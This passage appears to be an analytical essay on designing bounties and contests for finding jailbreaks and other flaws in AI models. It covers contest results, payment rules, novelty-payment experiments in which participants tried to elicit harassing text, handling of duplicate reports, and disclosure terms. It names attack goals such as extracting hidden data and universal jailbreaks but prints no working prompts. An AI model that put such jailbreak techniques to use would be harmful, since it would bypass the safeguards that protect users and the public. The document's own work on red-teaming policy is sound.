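In September 2025 the bounty platform HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal hidden data. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report the results in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 504 entrants, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11. The easiest task had 213 solvers and the final one had 74.

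The easy tasks were poor measures of skill. The typical successful entrant solved 10 of the 11 and took about 19 minutes from opening a first task to solving one. The 98% success rate on the easiest task means less than it seems to, because it leaves out everyone who solved nothing. The final task, which combined several defenses, was a much better measure. Fewer than half of the 170 people who opened it solved it.

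Participation can be far more unequal in an open-ended contest. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 of their 464 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and about 88% of successes. Those 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. If the same people led on both measures, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the rest. That would make them more persistent rather than more skilled, for the most part, unless they chose harder targets.

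But some successful attacks were much more informative than others. When the organizers retried a sample of them, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A sponsor that wants to find flaws in its best-defended model therefore depends on a small number of people, even if thousands can break a weak one.

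Larger prize pools seem to attract more participants. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest had about four times the prize money of the later one and about four times as many participants. Both pools came to about $86 per person, which could happen if people kept entering until the average share fell to the same level. The contests differed in length, publicity and tasks, so this may be a coincidence. Tullock's model would also predict similar effort per person. Participants averaged about 900 attempts in the four-week contest and 590 in the three-week one.

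### Why finders work for less than a wage

An average of $86 for several weeks of competition suggests that most people did not enter for the money. Even the top 50 in the $40,000 contest would have received only about $700 each if prizes had been proportional to successes. At one minute per attempt, this is less than $9 an hour.

Fame, access and the chance of a job can be worth more than cash. A place near the top of a public ranking helps someone without a degree or contacts show employers what they can do, and Gray Swan explicitly offered job interviews. Anthropic's early bounty participants could test safeguards that nobody else outside the company had seen, which could lead to a paper for a researcher. These rewards are cheap for the sponsor, but they lose much of their value if a confidentiality agreement stops finders from talking about what they did. A secret program therefore has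 to pay more in cash.

Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which Akgul and colleagues found that rewards were among bounty hunters' most important motives. They also cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which higher bonuses improved online workers' results if the workers believed that effort would make a difference. Similarly, doubling the reward for a universal jailbreak may achieve little if finders think the model can't be broken. Publishing evidence that earlier finders came close might do more.

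### The effect of instructions

A sponsor can also change what finders discover by rewriting the instructions, which costs almost nothing. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, published in November. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some named one area of risk, while others asked for any bad behavior.

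They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds that an attack would succeed by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of target model. If 17% of attacks succeed, a factor of 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%, and 1.31 raises it to about 21%. A developer that finds few flaws of one kind may therefore have a robust model, or it may have asked for the wrong thing.

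Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category and 17.3% when they added a specific example of the harm. The final increase came entirely from attacks involving psychological harm. For the other two types of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more detailed. For physical harm, this was partly because one well-guarded target refused explicit requests for the most serious content.

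Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). This is a problem for bounties, because a sponsor needs definitions to decide whom to pay. But none of the five original texts came in versions both with and without examples, or with and without definitions, so other differences between the texts may explain these results. They are not enough reason to remove definitions from a bounty's rules.

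The attackers were also AI models, and nobody paid them. People might ignore instructions that a model follows literally, or do whatever wins the most prize money instead. A success rate doesn't measure whether the attacks found anything new. The study is still a good reason for sponsors to publish their instructions with their results, since participants in two contests with the same prizes may have been asked for different things.

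### Open entry or vetting

Open entry attracts talented unknown people, but also many worthless reports. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join a bounty and each sends two bad reports, which take half an hour each to reject. At $100 an hour, the sponsor spends $100,000 on triage. If ten of the newcomers are excellent, the sponsor has paid $10,000 to find each one. That may be a good price, but AI tools make bad reports quicker to write. In July 2026 GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

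Vetting reduces this work and lets a sponsor keep dangerous material away from strangers, but it also takes effort. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company reviewed over 1,000 applications for its cybersecurity grants in two years and funded 28 projects. A sponsor who selects people by reputation will also tend to pass over those who are not yet known. OpenAI went further in November 2026, announcing that researchers from one security firm, Cathedral, would test its defenses alongside its own staff. Such a partnership allows much deeper access than a bounty, but it brings in only one firm's employees.

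A sponsor can avoid some of this trade-off by vetting people on their results. The figures from Bozdemir and colleagues imply that 123 entrants solved all ten of the easier tasks, and that 72 of them also solved the final, hardest one. Using the ten tasks as an entrance test would have excluded three quarters of registrants, but only two of the 74 people who solved the final task. The test would partly have selected for free time, and a different final task might have needed different skills. But automated tasks take little work to mark, and they give unknown people a fair chance.

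For biological and other dangerous flaws, an entrance test can't replace a background check, because a skilled person may have bad intentions. The sponsor can still use the test to decide whose background is worth checking.

### OpenAI's increase in November 2026

OpenAI's recent increase will test some of these ideas, though only for software flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that the company raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The November 2026 increase that Pogorelec reported kept the $100,000 maximum, before bonuses, and more than quadrupled the typical rewards below it.

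Google's experience suggests that this could be an expensive way to get more reports. If average pay quadrupled and finders responded as Google's did overall, OpenAI would receive about 60% more findings for roughly six and a half times the money. An elasticity is unreliable over such a large change, and OpenAI may have other aims. Its engineers already use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, so it may be paying outsiders to find what those models miss. The new loyalty bonuses also reward experienced finders, who accounted for much of Google's improvement.

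The increase does not directly reward finding jailbreaks or misbehavior. It gives people who could earn up to $7,500 from OpenAI's public safety bounty a stronger reason to look for software bugs instead. If OpenAI published monthly totals for both programs, they could help reveal such a shift, though the safety bounty has made so few awards that only a large change would be visible.

### Choosing a design for the finders it attracts

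Google's results support offering very high rewards for a few severe, well-defined flaws and modest rewards for everything else. Professionals can respond to a published price whenever they have time, and a sponsor gains little by paying more for flaws that people already report. The case for this approach is strongest for universal jailbreaks and weakest for misbehavior, which is hard to price in advance.

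Successes are concentrated among a few persistent people, which is a good reason to use an open contest to find them. The sponsor can then invite the best into a private bounty and pay them properly. A contest open only to established experts would lose this advantage.

A sponsor could vet participants less in a subsidized market, because people who trade on worthless claims lose their own money. But the finder in the earlier example needed about $28,900 to profit fully from a jailbreak, and needing that much money would exclude many of the unknown people whom an open contest attracts. No study has measured who would trade in such a market.

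The framing study favors contests for a different reason, which is that they suit experiments. An organizer with several hundred entrants could randomly give them different instructions, or different rewards for the same success, then count the new kinds of flaw each group found. Gray Swan now holds contests often enough to repeat such a test. The results would show how higher pay affects the search for flaws in AI models much more directly than a change in what Google pays can.

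## Duplicated effort and gaps in coverage

A sponsor that attracts more finders may just receive more reports of the same flaws. Suppose 50 people test a model, and each has a 20% chance of finding an obvious flaw and a 1% chance of finding an obscure one. On average, ten people will report the obvious flaw, and nine of those reports will be duplicates. The chance that anybody finds the obscure flaw is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or only 39%.

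Now suppose 25 of these people concentrate on the neglected part of the model, which raises each one's chance of finding the obscure flaw to 5%. At least one of them will then find it 72% of the time, even if the other 25 never look there. Those other 25 will still find the obvious flaw 99.6% of the time. The sponsor nearly doubles its chance of learning about the obscure flaw, with almost no drop in its chance of learning about the obvious one.

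Finders rarely divide the work neatly. They start with similar ideas about what might be wrong, and most programs keep reports secret, so they can't see what others have tried. *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, a mathematical analysis of open-ended design contests, concludes that searchers cluster in the same parts of the design space and that the breadth of the search grows only with the logarithm of their number. If finders behave this way, going from 100 to 1,000 of them widens the search no more than going from 10 to 100.

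Duplicates make up 30–40% of submissions to software bounties, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Someone may spend weeks on a bug and earn nothing because someone else reported it first, so people rush to new programs with high rewards and easy bugs. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) points out that people hurrying to be first often leave out essential details, and that a later, more useful report then counts as a duplicate.

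### How payment rules change the search

Suppose each flaw carries a reward of $10,000 and every finder must choose one to look for, with a 20% chance of finding the obvious flaw or a 5% chance of finding the obscure one. Finders know these odds and how many people are looking for each flaw, and they switch whenever they would earn more by switching. They end up as follows:

| Payment rule | Finders looking for the obscure flaw | Chance that somebody finds it | Chance that somebody finds the obvious flaw |
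|---|---|---|---|
| Every success earns the full reward | 0 of 50 | Only by accident | Over 99.9% |
| The first finder takes the reward, or all its finders share it | 19 | 62% | 99.9% |
| Novelty payment: full reward for the first report, 5% for each copy | 15 | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| A finder earns the reward only if nobody else finds the flaw | 35 | 83% | 96% |
| One $20,000 prize for the rarest flaw, shared by its finders | 50 | 92% | Only by accident |

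When every success earns the full reward, the obvious flaw is worth four times as much to a finder, no matter how many others report it. Ranking people by their number of successes has the same effect, because each flaw adds one point. Gray Swan reduced this problem by allowing only one score per model and scenario, so the most persistent finders eventually ran out of easy points.

Paying only the first finder works better than its critics suggest. If all 50 people look for the obvious flaw, each can expect $200, while anyone who switches to another flaw can expect $500. Still, too few people switch. If they split evenly, those looking for the obvious flaw would average $398 and the others $289, so some would go back to the obvious one. Sharing the reward leads to the same division, because a one-in-ten chance of $10,000 and a tenth of $10,000 are both worth $1,000 on average. But sharing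 removes the race to be first, which gives finders time to write a proper report.

A novelty payment spreads people out slightly less in this example, because copies of the obvious flaw still earn something. Its advantage is that when two reports overlap only partly, the sponsor can pay for the new part without deciding whether the whole report is a duplicate.

Ranked prizes can also reward rarity too much. If the rarest flaw wins everything, all 50 people look for obscure flaws and nobody checks for obvious ones. *Inducing Variety*, by Letina and Schmutzler, analyzes contests in which nobody knows the best approach beforehand, so the buyer wants entrants to try different ones. The best contest for the buyer lets each entrant ask for either a low price or a high one. An entrant whose approach turns out much better than a rival's can ask for the high price and still win, which rewards entrants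 for being different only if the result is good.

Paying only a sole finder gives the best overall coverage in the table. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, k searchers each choose one site without knowing the others' choices, and the group's success is the total value of the sites that at least one person visits. If everyone at a site earns its full value, the group may cover only about 1/k of what it could have covered. If they share the value, the group always covers at least half. Paying only people who are alone at a site gives the best coverage that searchers can achieve without coordinating, and no other rule of this type always does so.

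The reason is that a finder adds to coverage only when nobody else finds the same flaw. If g people are looking for the obvious flaw, the chance that a particular one of them is its only finder is

0.2 × 0.8^(g − 1)

This is also how much that person raises the chance that somebody finds it, so expected pay is proportional to each person's contribution.

It would be hard to run a bounty this way, however. Before paying, the sponsor would have to wait to see whether anyone else reported the same flaw. Average earnings in the example would fall from about $325 to $88, and many people would leave unless the sponsor raised the reward to around $37,000. Worse, someone who found an obvious and dangerous flaw would have little reason to report it, since other people would probably have found it too.

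All these calculations assume that finders know the odds. In practice, nobody knows that the obscure flaw exists, so a sponsor cannot post a special price for it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) lists the likely overlap between submissions among the uncertainties that make bounties hard to price. Finders still have to work out where to look, even if a payment rule encourages them to search in unusual places.

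### Testing novelty payments

Novelty payments are a central part of the testing market that Rehse, Valet and Walter proposed in 2024, and the three have since tested them. Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, reports two experiments from April and July 2025, with 521 and 554 participants. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and main tests in advance.

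Participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each held three conversations with a language model and tried to make it produce harassing text. An automated classifier scored every answer from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing). Other software turned each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. An answer's novelty was the distance between its list and that of the closest earlier answer by anyone in the same group. Earlier answers from the current conversation were excluded so that people could experiment freely.

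The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. One saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus based on it. The other saw both the harassment and novelty scores as they worked and earned a bonus based on their product. The best answer in each conversation determined the bonus.

Multiplying a bonus by a novelty score below 1 reduces it, and people who expect to earn less may not try as hard. The researchers therefore used two pay scales. In April, the novelty score ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could never earn more than the other group for the same answer. In July, they added 1 to the score, so the novelty group could never earn less. For example, an answer with a harassment score of 0.6 and a novelty score of 0.4 earned 60% of the standard bonus without novelty payments, 24% with them in April, and 84% with them in July. If novelty payments had done badly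 only in April, low pay could have been the reason.

They did badly both times:

| Average score | April, harassment only | April, with novelty payments | July, harassment only | July, with novelty payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

The novelty group was paid to maximize the combined score, but its score was about a fifth lower. The group produced less harassing text, and its answers were not noticeably more novel.

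The evidence that the combined score dropped is weaker than it first appears. The researchers had predicted an increase, so a test that allows for a change in either direction is fairer, and it gives p = 0.050 in April and p = 0.074 in July. The fall in harassment is more certain (p = 0.005 and p = 0.016). At the least, the experiments do not support the idea that novelty payments improve the search.

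Less effort is not a convincing explanation. The novelty group sent about 9% fewer messages in April, but the difference almost disappeared in July, when its potential pay was higher. The two groups also used similar methods, and the same methods generally produced less harassment in the novelty group. Walter plausibly attributes this to the difficulty of pursuing two goals at once, though the experiments did not measure attention directly. The novelty score also gave people little help, because a low score showed that others had already explored an area but not which areas remained unexplored.

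### A minimum level of harm

Novelty payments look better among the answers a sponsor would care about. Among answers with a harassment score of at least 0.5, the novelty group had higher average novelty in both April (0.42 against 0.41) and July (0.42 against 0.40). Its combined score was also higher in April (0.33 against 0.31), but the two groups' combined scores were about the same in July. With the minimum at 0.75, the novelty group had the higher combined score in July, and the difference in April was no longer statistically significant.

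The novelty payments seem to have produced more harmless answers without making the harmful ones less varied. A sponsor could pay for novelty only above a minimum level of harm, as Walter recommends. These figures don't show that such a rule would work, though. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the people who reached 0.5 under one payment rule may differ from those who reached it under the other. In a proper test, the sponsor would announce the minimum in advance and randomly choose who worked under it.

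Skill mattered more than the payment rule. Participants with above-median bonuses produced nearly all of the combined score. Part of this gap is inevitable because the bonuses depended on the same scores, but its size is still striking. Novelty payments did not help the top half either. A sponsor with a limited budget would probably gain more by recruiting and training good finders than by refining the payment formula.

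The experiments are weaker evidence about expert finders. The participants had no special training and typically finished in about 35 minutes, while someone looking for a universal jailbreak may work for weeks and has time to think about both goals. The researchers chose an old, weakly guarded model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, so that ordinary people would succeed often enough to measure. They also studied only harassment, which is easier for a classifier to score than deception by an agent or help with a weapon.

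The July experiment removed the objection about low pay, but it tested a much weaker incentive to be original. Doubling an answer's novelty from 0.3 to 0.6 doubled the bonus in April but raised it by only 23% in July, because even a complete copy earned the full harassment bonus.

The novelty score may also have rewarded the wrong thing, because it measured differences in what the model wrote. Average novelty was similar whichever method people used. Someone who found a new way past a model's safeguards could score poorly if the resulting text resembled earlier answers, while a familiar method applied to an unusual topic could score well. Developers usually care more about the method, because blocking it may prevent many different harmful answers. Expert validators might recognize a new method that the software missed, but they could not give thousands of people instant scores.

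### When a duplicate is useful

Once one report has established that a flaw exists, duplicates show the sponsor how easy it is to find. If ten out of 50 finders report a flaw, a typical searcher has about a 20% chance of finding it. If 20 attackers search equally hard, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 99%. For a flaw that only one of the 50 finders reports, that chance is about 33%. If both flaws would do equal harm, the developer should first fix the one reported more often.

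Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, apply this idea to the web browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). They argue that the value of a report depends on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the developer fixed it. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so they use the rate at which a second person independently reports the same flaw as a proxy.

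Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, about 15% of them duplicates, and 6,066 for Firefox, about 21% of them duplicates. Second reports of a flaw tended to arrive within a few days of the first, even after accounting for developers fixing some flaws quickly. After that, the rate of second reports fell and stayed low for a long time. The researchers conclude that a limited pool of flaws is quick and easy to find, while others may stay hidden for years.

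A developer that has just released a model could use the same pattern. Several matching reports in the first week would be a reason to act immediately. A report that nobody repeats is less urgent, unless the flaw could cause severe harm. If a jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon, even a small chance that an attacker will find it is too high.

Attackers and paid finders sometimes look in different places. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. In Firefox, about 63% of these were critical, compared with 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that attackers will miss a flaw because only one finder reported it.

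Duplicates can also help a sponsor estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, and another, working separately, finds 30, including 15 of the same ones. The second team found 75% of the flaws on the first team's list. If it also found 75% of all flaws, there are 40 in total, and the two teams together have missed five. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate is too low when some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. A sponsor should therefore treat it as a minimum.

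None of this works if people stop reporting duplicates. A sponsor could pay a small fixed sum, perhaps $50, for each independent duplicate that arrives before the flaw is fixed. In the example with 50 finders, the nine duplicates would cost $450, which is cheap for learning that the flaw is easy to find. The payment has to be small, or people will return to looking for obvious flaws.

### Why reducing duplicates can cost a firm money

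Many bounty platforms penalize people for submitting duplicates. HackerOne, for instance, lowers their reputation score, which may affect which programs they can join later. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) finds that such penalties can leave a firm worse off even when they reduce duplicates.

Their model describes a firm and a crowd of hackers searching for a single flaw. Some hackers have little to gain from misusing it and will report it for a modest reward. Others will misuse it unless the reward is high enough, and a few will misuse it whatever the firm offers. Zhou and Hui call the resulting mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The chance that a particular searcher finds the flaw first is

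xᵢ / (d + x_f + X)

where xᵢ is that searcher's effort, x_f is the firm's own effort, X is the total effort of all the hackers and d is the difficulty of the search. This is Tullock's contest formula with an added chance that nobody succeeds.

A bounty helps the firm by getting hackers to do some of the searching and by leading some would-be attackers to report the flaw instead. But a reward high enough to win over a potential attacker also goes to people who were never a serious threat. A larger crowd of harmless but inefficient hackers can therefore make a bounty less attractive to the firm.

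To study duplicates, Zhou and Hui assume that hackers who take part in the bounty produce more worthless reports as they search harder. If they submit b such reports for each unit of effort, their total effort is Y, and the firm spends θ units of effort checking each report, the firm has

x_f − θbY

left for its own search. A penalty reduces this burden by making hackers check their findings before submitting them. But checking takes time that they could have spent searching. The penalty lowers the firm's payoff when the firm is sufficiently bad at finding flaws compared with the hackers, and worthless reports are sufficiently rare or cheap to handle.

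For example, a firm might receive reports of ten new flaws and 30 duplicates each month. Rejecting a duplicate costs $50, and learning about a new flaw is worth $5,000 after paying the reward. Penalizing duplicates eliminates them and saves $1,500, but finders spend a fifth of their time checking for duplicates and discover only eight flaws. The firm loses $10,000 worth of discoveries. If rejecting a duplicate cost $500, the penalty would save $15,000 and be worthwhile.

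The firm can avoid this trade-off by making duplicates cheaper to handle, without slowing the finders' search. In the model, better sorting helps the firm whenever the technology is not too expensive. Zhou and Hui cite research in which software identified duplicate reports with up to 98% accuracy. Jailbreaks are likely to be harder to match than software bugs.

Penalizing duplicate reports is probably harder to justify for AI models than for ordinary software. Finders usually can't tell whether someone has already reported a jailbreak, so a penalty would punish them for bad luck and discourage them from reporting anything that looked obvious.

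But the model contains only one flaw, so it cannot show whether a penalty would push people toward neglected parts of a system. It also gives duplicates no value. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* explains in an endnote that it uses "duplicate" and "invalid" interchangeably, and gives the example of a leaked password that the firm has already changed. A second report of a working jailbreak does have value, because it is evidence that attackers can find the jailbreak too.

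### Telling finders where to search

A sponsor can also reduce crowding by assigning finders to different areas. Suppose a model has 50 equally important areas and each of 50 finders picks one at random. They will cover about 32 areas and leave 18 untouched. If the sponsor assigns each finder a different area, they will cover all 50. Collet and Korman show that the random result is close to the worst case, since searchers who make the best possible independent choices always cover more than 63% of the value that a coordinator could cover.

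A sponsor can assign work without revealing anyone's findings. A contest organizer could give each group a different set of scenarios every week, and a bounty program could offer temporary bonuses for areas that have received few reports. Walter suggests showing finders a map of what others have explored, or having them search broadly before they concentrate on producing harmful answers. Either would give finders more guidance than a single novelty score.

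The sponsor's list of areas will also have gaps, and an assigned finder may know little about the subject. Someone with an unusual idea should be free to pursue it. A sponsor with 50 finders might assign areas to 35 of them and let the other 15 search wherever they like, then compare how many new flaws each group reports. Choosing the groups at random would make the comparison fair, and the sponsor could adjust the split in the next round.

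## When findings reach the developer and the public

Finders duplicate each other's work partly because programs keep reports secret. Publishing every report immediately would reduce the duplication, but it would also make every working jailbreak available to anyone. Software companies and security researchers argued over this trade-off for years before settling on coordinated disclosure, which AI developers have adopted only in part.

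### Coordinated disclosure in software

A finder reports the flaw privately and agrees to stay silent for a limited time, traditionally a few months, so no single company can suppress the finding forever. The company writes a fix and sends it to users, and then the finder can publish. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can deal with all of them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has accepted reports, arranged fixes and published advisories since 1988.

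Delaying publication keeps attackers from learning about the flaw before the fix is ready. The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry. Once the flaw is published, users know to install the fix, and other engineers can more easily avoid the same mistake.

One of these reasons is weaker for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can update it for everyone without users installing anything. But a business that built a product on the model may still need to know that it was exposed. If the weights are open, an update doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

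### Why jailbreaks fit the system badly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the company can fix the flaw. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. Somebody has to decide when a partial improvement with this drawback counts as a fix.

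Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. It had its new classifier within about two weeks, but that classifier was for one specific technique. If the finder must stay silent until the developer declares the flaw fixed, the silence may never end, but a fixed end date may let the finder publish an attack that still works. A sensible compromise would be a fixed date that an independent referee can postpone after confirming that the attack still works and is dangerous.

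A jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, one reusable attack succeeded on 58% of the tasks with one of Google's models and 33% with models from Cohere and Meta. Reporting the attack only to Google would have left Cohere and Meta exposed. Models from the same developer tended to share even more weaknesses, so a model may also have flaws found in its predecessor.

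The third difficulty is that publishing a jailbreak can be dangerous, because the text that proves the flaw may be all an attacker needs. A software advisory can often identify the faulty component without including a working attack. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observes that flaws in machine learning models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws but can be easy to exploit.

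One of the four scores in the draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners measures how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating. A sponsor who used the scale to set rewards would need to leave this score out, or finders could increase their pay by publishing their work before submitting it.

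### One jailbreak under three designs

Suppose someone discovers a universal jailbreak that works on two companies' models, and only one of the companies has a standing bounty. The finder has good reason to report it to that company immediately, because waiting won't increase the reward, and in the meantime somebody else may report the same method or the company may change its model. The company can start working on a fix as soon as it gets the report, but the other company and the public learn only what the bounty's terms allow.

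A contest that opens on April 30 gives the finder a reason to wait. If the bounty pays B now, the contest pays P in T days, and the flaw has a chance h of becoming worthless each day, the finder expects to earn more by waiting when

P(1 − h)^T > B

If a finder can take a $10,000 bounty now or wait 60 days for a $50,000 prize, a 1% daily risk of losing the prize makes waiting worth about $27,400. At 3%, waiting is worth only about $8,000, and the finder should report the flaw now. The two options are equal at about 2.6%. In the browser data that Atefi and colleagues studied, second reports of a flaw usually came within days and then became rare. A finder whose flaw no one else has reported in the first week may therefore expect little competition, which makes holding an obscure flaw more attractive.

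Software contests such as Pwn2Own create this incentive. Entrants demonstrate previously unknown attacks on current products and prepare them before the event, so some delay in reporting is part of the format. Outsiders can't easily tell how long the delay is, because only the finder knows when they found the flaw. A vendor could look for hoarding by checking whether reports to its ordinary bounty program fall in the weeks before each contest and recover afterward. Without such data, the claim that contests cause serious hoarding is an inference from the incentives.

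The incentive to save attacks was probably weaker in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. Model names were hidden and new scenarios appeared every week, so nobody could prepare a complete entry. Most of the prize money rewarded many successes, so a single saved attack was worth little. The organizers also saw each method as soon as somebody used it and could warn a developer the same day, although fixing a model mid-contest would spoil the comparison. An early fix matters more than a fair ranking when the method is very dangerous.

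Bounties that open and close can also encourage hoarding. OpenAI stopped taking applications for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty on June 22, 2026, and announced the continuous program on July 9. A newcomer who discovered a universal jailbreak between those dates had a financial reason to keep quiet for up to 17 days.

In a subsidized market, the finder can buy contracts on March 1 and push up the price. The higher price may alert everyone watching the market weeks before the developer sees the method.

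The Amazon finding shows how much trouble a warning without details can cause. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the administration at the time cited a "highly credible trusted partner," while Anthropic said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

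After reviewing the report, Anthropic concluded that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic was judging its own product, but if it was right, the model was offline for more than two weeks because of a fairly minor jailbreak. Officials would learn even less from a jump in a market price than they knew in June, because the jump would have no named source.

A market sponsor could close this gap by making large traders submit their evidence first. Anyone who wanted to buy more than 1,000 contracts, for example, might have to give the method to a referee, who would send it to the developer before allowing the trade. But people with a well-founded suspicion and no working attack could make only small trades, so the price would reflect less of what they know.

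Existing bounty terms would also hinder a market for flaws. In its software bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they receive written confirmation, and forbids them to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. A finder who bought contracts before reporting a flaw might break the first rule, because the purchase could move the price and so signal that a flaw exists. The policy does not cover jailbreaks, but a developer that wanted a market in them would have to write different terms.

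### What finders are allowed to publish

The terms vary greatly, even within one company:

| Program | May the finder publish? | May the finder warn other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 | No; the confidentiality agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications | The program page gives no exception |
| Anthropic's invite-only jailbreak bounty | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
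| Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic's software bounty | Yes, after written confirmation | Yes, about similar flaws in their services |

The terms in the first row come from OpenAI, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms in the next two rows. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave's organization, FAR AI, tests models for developers, so both have direct experience of the system and a stake in changing it. They argue that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

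The argument for some secrecy is strong. A person who publishes a working biological jailbreak can't take it back, and the model's answers remain dangerous after the developer blocks the method. A confidentiality agreement also lets a developer show finders safeguards it hasn't released. This second reason applies to Anthropic's bounty, which has given participants early access to new classifiers, but it is much weaker for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, which tested a product already on sale.

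But the agreements cover far more than dangerous text. Someone who signs one may not be allowed to tell other developers that their models have the same weakness, or tell the public that a company took six months to respond. Customers have to rely on the company's account of its safeguards. Researchers who want to study why the safeguards failed can't see the evidence, and other people may spend weeks rediscovering the same weakness.

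Strict terms may also drive away the people a sponsor wants. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them." A commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that OpenAI's biology bounty fit their interests well but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." These are individual opinions, and nobody has counted how many skilled finders stay away.

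Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. This would preserve most of the safety benefit of secrecy. Even a general description can help a skilled attacker, so the developer should be able to object to particular details, and an outside expert should settle disputes.

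They attribute Anthropic's more open terms for cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure after the government's intervention. That may be right, but the subject matter could also explain some of the difference. Defenders can repair a software vulnerability once they know about it, while instructions for making a pathogen do much less to help the public protect itself. But this difference in risk doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to warn another developer about a biological jailbreak.

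Contests have generally released more than bounties. Gray Swan and its sponsors published success rates for named models in the 2025 contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes shortened examples of successful attacks. The paper also announced plans to release the test cases publicly. Competing developers could therefore learn from the same evidence, which rarely happens with a bounty. Publishing attacks is also risky, because attacks that beat one model may work on models whose developers did not take part and have not prepared.

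### Many companies have no terms for jailbreaks

Someone who finds a flaw in a less prominent company's AI product may have nowhere to send it. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from lists by the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a program that accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies gave only a contact address or similar channel.

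Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues counted which types their policies accepted and which they excluded:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

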